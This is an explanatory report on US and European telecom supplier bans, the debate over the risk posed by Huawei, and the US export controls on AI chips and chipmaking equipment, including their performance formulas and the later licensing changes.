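In the United States, the main tool is the Covered List, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC adds equipment or services only when Congress or a national security body has determined that they pose an unacceptable risk. The first list, in March 2021, included Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies that make cameras and two-way radios.

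At first, a listing only stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on the equipment, so they could still buy from Huawei with their own money. Congress closed that gap with the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which relies on the FCC's long-standing power to authorise radio devices. Almost any device that emits radio waves needs FCC authorisation before a company can import or sell it in the United States. Since November 2022, the FCC has refused new authorisations for covered equipment. Manufacturers could still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep using them.

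To get rid of installed equipment, Congress chose to pay. The FCC estimated in September 2020 that replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in subsidised networks would cost $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December for carriers with up to 10 million customers. The carriers then asked for about $5.6 billion. Part of the increase came from Congress, which had raised the size limit from 2 million customers. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of the claims, which left a shortfall:

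$4.98 billion − $1.90 billion = $3.08 billion

The FCC therefore paid each carrier only about 40 per cent of its approved costs. Some carriers could not sign contracts for the rest of the work, and others warned that they would have to shut down parts of their networks in places where no competitor offered service. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. Carriers had a year from their first payment to finish, but the FCC granted many repeated six-month extensions. Huawei equipment therefore kept running in rural America for years, partly because of the funding shortage, even though Congress had designed the programme as an urgent security measure. The sum is much smaller than the European estimate because the large American carriers had little Chinese equipment to replace.

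### Carriers, laboratories and cables

The US government also acted against the Chinese companies that carry calls and data. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a company needs the FCC's permission to offer phone service between the United States and other countries. In May 2019 the FCC refused China Mobile's application, which had been pending since 2011. It revoked the permission of China Telecom's American subsidiary in October 2021, then did the same to China Unicom's subsidiary and two smaller firms, Pacific Networks and ComNet, in early 2022. The FCC reasoned that the Chinese government owned these companies and could make them intercept or misroute American traffic. China Telecom argued that it had a right to a hearing before an administrative judge, but a federal appeals court upheld the revocation in December 2022.

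In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories from testing devices for authorisation if a foreign adversary's government or a blacklisted company owns 10 per cent or more of the lab. A privately owned lab in China could still qualify. The FCC estimated that labs in China tested about 75 per cent of the electronics bound for the American market. A dishonest lab might pass a device that broke the technical rules or conceal a component from a banned supplier. That October the FCC also decided to refuse devices that contain covered companies' communications modules, so that Huawei's modules could not enter the market inside another firm's product.

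In 2020 the US executive branch advised the FCC to refuse a direct link between Los Angeles and Hong Kong on a subsea cable backed by Google and Facebook. The two companies dropped the Hong Kong connection and used only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. The FCC decided such cases individually until August 2025, when it adopted general rules. It now presumes that it should refuse a cable licence to any applicant controlled by a foreign adversary, restricts the leasing of capacity to such companies and bars Covered List equipment from new cable systems. The European Commission also intends to extend its removal rules to submarine cables, fixed networks and satellites, according to The Next Web.

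### Bans on whole categories of product

The latest additions to the Covered List depart from the reasoning used against Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC added all new models of foreign-made drones and their critical components. Congress had asked for a security review of DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, but the listing also covered drones from allied countries. In January 2026 the FCC granted an exemption until the end of that year to drones that the Pentagon had vetted and to those with enough American content.

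The FCC added foreign-made home routers to its Covered List on 23 March 2026. The security determination behind the listing covers consumer routers produced in any foreign country, and production includes any major stage of development or manufacture, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026). Nearly all consumer routers come from abroad. Existing authorisations stay valid, but manufacturers can make few changes to approved models, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026). Software updates may continue until 1 March 2027. A manufacturer can seek conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security, but it must disclose details of its investors and supply chain, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*.

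Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports that the FCC's stated reasons include a "supply chain vulnerability" that could disrupt the economy and national defence. This reasoning favours making routers in the United States and treats dependence on an ally as a risk too. The argument Huawei's critics made, that Beijing could give the company orders, cannot justify banning a router designed and built in Germany.

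The FCC has also proposed to stop the import and marketing of some equipment that it authorised before listing it in 2024 or earlier, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

### From equipment to data

A government that fears interception through Chinese equipment also has reason to worry about data that Chinese companies can buy. American data brokers sell phone location records, which a buyer could use to identify soldiers at a base and trace them to their homes. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts such transfers to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or companies, and people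 who live there or work for any of them.

The rule applies when a transaction, or a series of transactions over 12 months, involves data on more than a set number of Americans:

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
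| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule also covers encrypted data and data with names removed, because a buyer might decrypt the records or work out whom they describe. It applies to any amount of data about government personnel or about locations around certain government sites.

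The rules ban American companies outright from selling or licensing the data to a covered buyer, and from giving such a buyer access to bulk genomic and similar molecular data or to the human samples from which a laboratory could extract them. For other data, a company may still hire a Chinese cloud provider, employ an engineer in Shanghai or accept a Chinese investor if it follows federal security requirements designed to keep the sensitive records out of their reach. The rules exempt some services, including ordinary telecom and banking.

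A broker selling to a buyer in any other foreign country must have a contract that forbids the buyer from reselling the data to a country of concern, and must report any violations it learns of. The rule does not cover most sales within the United States, so the same location records are still sold openly there. A Chinese agency could try to buy them illegally through an American front company, and the broker might have no way of knowing.

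## Does banning a supplier make a network safer?

Governments banned Huawei from their networks because of what China might order it to do. No government has published proof that Huawei carried out such an order, so the dispute is about how to respond to a risk that may never materialise.

### Three views of the risk

Supporters of a ban point out that a base station stays in service for years and that the supplier keeps writing its software throughout. If Beijing can give the supplier orders, the operator has to guess what Beijing will want a decade from now, perhaps during a war over Taiwan. The supplier's good behaviour so far is little help in predicting that. Pieke, Drinhausen and Ohlberg, of the German research institute MERICS, therefore call the choice of a 5G supplier "a matter of political trust". On this view no inspection of the supplier's code is enough, because engineers cannot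 learn a government's future intentions from it.

Until 2020, British officials assumed that every supplier's equipment has flaws that a hostile state may find, so operators should build networks that can survive a bad component. Operators can have the equipment tested, buy from several suppliers, watch for unusual traffic and keep the riskiest vendor out of the core. Britain briefly capped Huawei's share of the 5G radio network at 35 per cent, under which an order to shut down its equipment would have disabled about a third of that network. Mixing suppliers does less to protect privacy than to keep the network running, because a compromised base station exposes everyone connected to it, whoever made the others.

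Huawei and the Chinese government call the bans discrimination. Their best argument is that Huawei has supplied Western operators for about two decades, under closer scrutiny than any competitor, and no government has published evidence of sabotage or spying by the company. Britain imposed its ban after a change in American export rules, not after a new finding about the equipment. The United States has since banned new home routers from allied countries too, which suggests that industrial policy plays some part. According to The Star's *Huawei takes Sweden to court following 5G ban* (2022), Huawei opened arbitration against Sweden that year, arguing that the ban broke Sweden's international obligations. The tribunal held its hearing in London in late 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024).

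A Swedish appeals court upheld a ban on Huawei based on the security service's concerns (TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*). In March 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave the EU's highest court similar advice in a case from Estonia, whose government gave the operator Elisa only temporary permits for Huawei equipment. She proposed that states may exclude a manufacturer that threatens national security, as long as the measure is proportionate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. She would also require real evidence of a threat (Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*). Her opinion does not bind the court, and it concerns whether governments may impose bans, not whether bans work.

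### What China's intelligence law requires

Supporters of the bans rely heavily on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). These are its main provisions:

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 7 | Every organisation and citizen must assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep it secret |
| 10 | Intelligence agencies may operate at home and abroad |
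| 14 | Agencies may require organisations and citizens to give necessary help |
| 17 | Agencies may requisition communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment |
| 28 | Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime |
| 8 and 27 | Agencies must respect human rights and lawful interests, and anyone may report or sue an agency that exceeds its powers |

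No article gives a company the right to refuse, and none requires a court to approve an order.

John Suffolk, Huawei's head of cybersecurity, told British lawmakers that no Chinese law obliged the company to work with the government on anything, according to the Washington Examiner's *Huawei claims Chinese spy law doesn't apply to tech giant*. Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law makes that claim hard to accept. Zhong Lun, the Beijing law firm that wrote an opinion for Huawei, argued more narrowly to the Financial Times that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would also violate the privacy principle in China's constitution. The law does not mention backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this reasoning "disingenuous" because it avoids the broader duty to cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner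 at another Beijing firm, said Huawei "cannot refuse".

Other Chinese laws strengthen the case against Huawei. Under the counter-espionage rules quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, an organisation that refuses help it is legally required to give is treated as intending to obstruct the security agencies. Pieke and colleagues note that Huawei's legal analysis leaves out the State Security Law, which they consider the key part of the system. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions Zhong Lun's independence, since a Communist Party member co-wrote its opinion and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment or prison. This reduces the opinion's value as independent advice, but it doesn't make the opinion wrong, and Wang disagreed with it publicly from Beijing.

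The law's reach over foreign subsidiaries is less clear. Article 10 allows agencies to work abroad but does not specify whether a Chinese company's British or German subsidiary must help them. This matters less for telecom equipment, because Huawei's developers in China produce the software and an agency could give its order there.

Chinese state media reply that other countries have similar laws, and CGTN's *U.S. shall stop accusing China's National Intelligence Law* quotes a commentator who sees no difference from American practice. Western governments do have such powers. For example, Britain's Telecommunications Act of 1984 let ministers give operators national security directions. But companies in these countries can resist in public, as Apple did in 2016 when it fought an FBI demand to help unlock an iPhone. The stronger argument against Huawei is therefore based more on China's political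 practice than on the wording of one law. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the 2017 law partly formalized what China's agencies already did, so repealing it would probably reassure few governments.

### What British inspectors found

The most detailed public evidence about Huawei's equipment comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the highest level of British security clearance, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say on what they examined. The head of the NCSC chaired the board that oversaw the work, with a Huawei executive as deputy. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed to the critical findings in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation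 Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Many were elementary, such as default login details, weak encryption and memory errors that an outsider could trigger. An attacker with enough access could have used them to read users' traffic or stop part of a network. The board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risk.

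The inspectors also struggled to confirm that the software they were reviewing was the software running in the network. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other programs turn it into a binary, the file that runs inside a base station. Reviewing the source code is useful only if the binary in the network came from it, so the inspectors tried to rebuild Huawei's binaries from its source code. They found build computers cluttered with files from earlier work, and tools that could produce different results from the same input. By the end of 2019 they had matched eight product builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020), but each match took a special project and did not come from Huawei's normal process.

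In both reports the NCSC blamed poor engineering and said it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. That counts against the suspicion that Huawei had filled its products with deliberate backdoors, but it is weaker evidence that there were none at all, because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake and the inspectors had hundreds of mistakes to sort through. A Chinese agency could also exploit an accidental flaw. The centre normally reported flaws to Huawei, the operators and the NCSC at the same time. In 2019 it found one so serious that it withheld the full details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain.

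Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) still found no overall improvement in quality. The NCSC judged that Huawei fell below the industry's basic good practice. But Britain published no comparable inspection of Ericsson or Nokia, so the reports cannot show whether replacing Huawei's equipment with theirs would leave fewer flaws.

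American sanctions made the inspections harder. The evaluation centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so the Entity List covered it too, which delayed some of its testing tools. Huawei also began replacing American components, which gave the inspectors new hardware to analyse. Critics are right that an American trade measure led to the British ban, but the NCSC's loss of confidence in the equipment was still a security problem.

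### Why inspection cannot rule out a later attack

Even a perfect inspection covers only the software that exists at the time. Suppose British engineers approve a base station's software and confirm that the operator is running it. An attack could then go as follows:

1. A Chinese agency secretly orders Huawei to add a hidden function to the next update.
2. Huawei signs the update with its digital key. The base station checks the signature, which confirms that the file came from Huawei but not that it is harmless.
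3. The operator installs the update quickly because it also repairs genuine flaws.
4. The hidden function copies traffic for a few days and deletes itself, or stays inactive until it receives a signal.

Inspecting every update before installation would close much of this gap, but the British centre could not work that fast. It aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years. Huawei issued large patches that changed much of a product's code, and the inspectors had to examine five versions of its 5G base station across four British operators. Operators can test updates on a separate network and block the supplier's remote access, but a function that waits for a signal might pass those tests too.

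Bloomberg reported an alleged case of this kind in 2021. Former officials said that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei update to an Australian operator's equipment in 2012, and that the code recorded communications, sent them to China and then deleted itself. Huawei rejected the allegation, and the Australian and American governments have not published technical evidence that outsiders could check.

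Hackers can also attack a network through a supplier's software updates without the supplier's agreement. In 2020 investigators found that Russian hackers had hidden code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software company, and that about 18,000 of its customers had installed it. A ban removes a supplier that China could order to attack, but operators still have to guard against attacks through the remaining suppliers.

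### Salt Typhoon

The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine major American phone and internet companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The group also targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was a presidential candidate. *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) also names Viasat, Charter and Windstream among hundreds of compromised companies. American officials said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen call records and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

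The hackers mostly used known weaknesses. According to WA SOC's *Cisco Publishes Known Exploitation Advisory* (2025), Cisco, the American network equipment maker, confirmed that the hackers had obtained genuine login details and had probably exploited a flaw it disclosed in 2018. Cisco had already issued a fix and found no sign that they had used a new flaw in its products. CISA (2025), the American cybersecurity agency, described related attacks in which hackers altered the software and settings of the large routers that carry operators' traffic so that they could stay inside unnoticed. A joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists flaws in products from the American firms Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and names Nokia's routers among other possible targets.

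The large American carriers had kept Huawei out of their networks for years, but Chinese hackers still obtained much of what officials feared a Huawei backdoor would give them. This is strong evidence that banning a supplier is not enough to make a network safe. It also suggests that fixing security flaws promptly and protecting passwords better would have done more against this attack than the programme to remove Huawei equipment from small rural carriers.

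A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years, Gallagher writes. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. This is uncertain, because one of the weaknesses the report warned about was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange call information, and former officials said the hackers used it only for early reconnaissance, not to break in.

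Supporters of bans can reply that China shouldn't be given a second way into networks just because it already has one. Outside hackers also have to avoid detection by the operator. T-Mobile found intruders early and largely escaped a wider breach. Four of its staff cut a cable at a data centre in Washington state to lock the intruders out, according to SC Media. An operator would find it harder to shut out its own supplier, because it needs that supplier to repair the network.

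Incomplete enforcement is another possible explanation. A bipartisan House investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners know nothing about its purpose, so the route alone does not show that the carrier took part.

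### Cost, delay and fewer suppliers

Estimates of the cost of a European ban vary widely. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that excluding Huawei and ZTE from Europe would cost €55 billion and delay 5G by 18 months. It attributed about half the cost to higher prices after the loss of competition. Oxford Economics, in a study commissioned by Huawei, estimated that excluding a major supplier would raise a country's 5G investment costs by 8 to 29 per cent. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated that replacing the equipment in Europe would cost only about $3.5 billion, because operators would soon have had to replace much of their older equipment anyway.

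The European Commission's 2026 estimate of €10.2 billion to €12.9 billion falls between these figures. That is roughly €23 to €29 over three years for each of the EU's about 450 million people. The operators pay first, and Ćapeta's opinion indicates that a government need not compensate them for removing the equipment, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026).

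These figures are forecasts, and several came from organisations with a stake in the result. Delays are hard to attribute to a ban because weak demand or slow planning permission can also hold up construction.

A ban also creates a security risk by reducing the number of suppliers. If three companies each held a third of a market, and one left and the others split its customers equally, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman score, a measure of concentration, would rise from 3,333 to 5,000. A fault at one supplier could then affect half the market instead of a third. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for more than 30 million people on the British O2 network for most of a day.

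Whether the price is reasonable depends mainly on how likely a serious attack is. In purely financial terms, a ban is worthwhile if:

reduction in the probability of an attack × loss from the attack > cost of the ban

If the ban cost €12.9 billion, the Commission's upper figure, it would have to reduce the probability of a hypothetical attack costing Europe €100 billion by about 13 percentage points to pay for itself. If the attack would cost €500 billion, a reduction of about 2.6 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out spying, whose damage is hard to express in money. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of such an attack, so people who agree on the cost can still disagree about the ban.

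### Evidence that could settle the argument

The most useful evidence for a ban would be a malicious update with Huawei's digital signature, published so that independent engineers could examine it. If the Australian allegation is correct, officials may have had similar evidence since 2012. More years without such a case would reassure governments only a little, because Beijing might save that kind of access for a war.

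Opponents of a ban would have a much stronger case if a Chinese company had openly refused an intelligence order, challenged it under Article 27 and stayed in business. They would also need Huawei to let outside inspectors rebuild every update from its source code and study the changes before operators installed it. Governments would need to inspect Ericsson and Nokia in the same way to find out whether their equipment is any safer.

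Researchers could also compare Sweden with Germany, where most 5G sites still had Huawei equipment four years after Sweden's ban. If operators in both countries had to report every intrusion, its cause and how long it lasted, researchers could check whether intrusions became rarer or shorter as operators removed Huawei equipment. They would have to allow for differences in how quickly operators fix known flaws. This comparison would measure everyday spying much better than the risk of a wartime shutdown.

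## How the chip bans decide what may be sold

The chip bans depend first on a chip's specifications, unlike the telecom bans, which depend on who made the equipment. A company that wants to sell an AI chip to China calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, then compares both with limits set by BIS to find out whether it needs a licence.

### TPP and performance density

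The formulas come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the largest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could perform in a second. Manufacturers count each of these steps as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. An exporter can therefore take the operations per second from the data sheet and multiply them by the bit length. Most AI chips can work with numbers of several lengths, and the exporter has to use the length that gives the highest TPP. For the H100, the calculation is:

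1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 bits = 15,832

The H100's figure is more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS counts only the speed for ordinary calculations.

Performance density stops companies from getting around the TPP limit with a larger number of small chips. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres:

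15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. BIS restricts any data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more once its TPP reaches 1,600. To escape the limits, Nvidia would have to divide the H100 into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, and the customer would then have to connect ten times as many chips. Adding cheap, older silicon wouldn't lower the density either, because the area used to calculate it includes only logic made with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced chips.

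These are the limits that BIS set in October 2023 for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection |
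| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming processors, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the seller has to notify BIS. The Entity List still applies to chips below every limit.

### Chips built to fit the limits

BIS's first limits, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This link speed mattered mainly for training, where chips constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so it needed a licence.

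Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 and H800, which it made for China, performed as many operations per second as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy both chips legally for about a year.

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from its test and added performance density, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, lists the H800 among the chips DeepSeek is thought to have used. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China, though it said it would generally approve sales to those countries. Sales to companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever the companies took delivery.

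Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of its processing capacity disabled:

296 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 bits = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

A seller would have had to notify BIS if the H20 had reached a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. It fell just short of both, so Nvidia could sell it to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence or a notification. Because BIS no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second of the H100.

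| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Above | Above |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Below | Below |

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but read its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. Memory speed often limits inference, and neither TPP nor performance density measures it. The H20 was therefore poor value for training a large model but well suited to running one.

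In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. It did this by letter, without changing the published limits. That summer the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales.

Nvidia followed the published rules throughout. Engineers can see from any exact limit what they may still build, and a company with billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake will build it. A vaguer test would be harder to design around, but also harder for exporters to follow. Some companies had already complained to BIS that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It was less willing to give companies more notice, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

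BIS also asked engineers in 2023 whether they could build chips that were useless for training very large models. It suggested, for example, a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely with each other but send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second outside the group. BIS could then have exempted such products from the limits. Customers could have used them for small and medium-sized jobs but would have struggled to join thousands of them together.

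### Chipmaking equipment and memory

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones with American tools. Since October 2022 exporters have therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese factory that makes any of the following, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra:

- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors, or from a manufacturing process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer
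- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 or more layers
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, made at 18 nanometres or less

The licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules that such a factory would use to make chips, including items too ordinary to appear on the control list. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of chipmaking machine to that list.

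The 2022 rule also restricted what work Americans could do for these factories. The American toolmakers Lam, KLA and Applied Materials had to withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced production lines at once. Their foreign competitors had to withdraw only engineers with US passports, as Goujon and colleagues point out. Japan and the Netherlands later controlled exports of spare parts and upgrades, but by February 2025 neither had agreed to stop its companies from servicing machines already in China.

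Washington wanted to end this servicing because the machines break down and drift out of adjustment without it. The toolmakers replied that Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over the work, and that foreign companies would no longer see what Chinese factories were doing. Goujon and colleagues agree with Washington about the effect of ending the servicing, arguing that foreign support gives SMIC time to improve its manufacturing. The toolmakers' argument is stronger for routine maintenance than for faults that only the manufacturer knows how to fix.

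In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over many more foreign chipmaking tools. Under the new rule, a tool built anywhere can need an American licence if it contains a single American chip. BIS exempted about 33 partner countries that it expected to apply their own controls, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea or Singapore.

The same package, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), introduced a control on HBM. Huawei's AI chips depended entirely on HBM from South Korea. BIS defined the limit by another density:

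Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the memory stack in square millimetres

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs an export licence. That threshold covered every generation of HBM in production when BIS imposed the control. The control applies to separate memory stacks but not to those already packaged with a processor, so HBM could still legally enter China in the H20 until April 2025. Goujon and colleagues note that the press reported the plan six months before BIS acted, which gave Huawei time to stockpile.

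### What a foundry has to prove

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make it. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under US law, but a foundry may not know what a customer's chip will do or who is behind the order. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious if a customer headquartered in China ordered a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. This guidance did not help when the customer concealed its links to China. In late 2024 it emerged that TSMC had unknowingly made processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips.

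In January 2025, BIS put the burden of proof on the manufacturer with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS now presumes that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a data-centre chip above the limits. From 31 January 2025 a foundry needed a licence to ship such a chip anywhere in the world, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), unless it could overcome the presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* and JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describe three ways to do so:

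- **By designer:** BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed the chip, and that company attests that the chip is below the limits.
- **By the foundry's own count:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors.
- **By a packager's count:** A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the number of transistors.

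The chip normally has to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. The number of transistors is only a rough guide to a chip's speed, but a manufacturer can estimate that number from the silicon without understanding the customer's design.

A customer could still get around the transistor count by ordering several smaller chips and combining them later. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* how a Chinese-funded front company in Southeast Asia might do this while keeping each order below 30 billion transistors.

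BIS closed this route on 19 November 2026. Designers based in China, Russia or another country in the US groups of concern can no longer rely on either transistor count, nor can designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. The same applies to designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These companies need to qualify as approved or authorised designers, or the manufacturer needs a licence.

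The change also affects legitimate businesses. 이 writes that small and medium-sized chip designers without BIS approval were the main users of the transistor counts. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are South Korean, and they may lose orders. A start-up in Singapore that designs a modest processor for cars may now have to wait for BIS approval before a foundry can ship the chip, even if the start-up has no connection with China.

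### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips almost anywhere. The rule would also have controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

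Eighteen close partners would have kept nearly unrestricted access, and China and other arms-embargoed countries would have stayed under an effective ban. Every other country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, would have had a cap on its imports of advanced chips for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Goujon and colleagues give the cap as a total TPP of 790 million. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 chips

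OpenAI alone had access to about 34 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. A country could have raised its cap by up to 100 per cent by aligning its own export controls with Washington's. The H20 did not count towards the cap, because its TPP was too low.

Operators that accepted American supervision could build much larger data centres. A cloud company from the United States or one of the eighteen partners could apply for an authorisation that exempted its chips from the national caps. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A provider from a capped country, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, could apply for a separate quota in each country where it built. Each quota started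 at about 40,000 H100-equivalents and rose to 320,000 in 2027.

The caps were meant to make it hard for China to obtain large numbers of chips through a country that received few, and to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries. But they treated many friendly governments as potential smugglers and divided the EU's single market, because some member states were partners and others were not. Goujon and colleagues also warned that fixed numbers of chips could soon be out of date in a fast-moving field. A government that disliked its cap might have turned to Huawei, though in 2025 Huawei could not have supplied many chips.

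In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026. In the meantime, it was unclear whether Chinese companies abroad still needed a licence to obtain the most powerful chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for these companies to another part of the regulations. If BIS was not enforcing the new provision, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could argue that it no longer needed a licence. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS rejected this argument and said that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout (Quartz, 2026).

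### Licences for the H200

The Trump administration loosened the limits for China itself. According to JD Supra, the President announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X there in return for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,832.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that are below both of these ceilings:

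| | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
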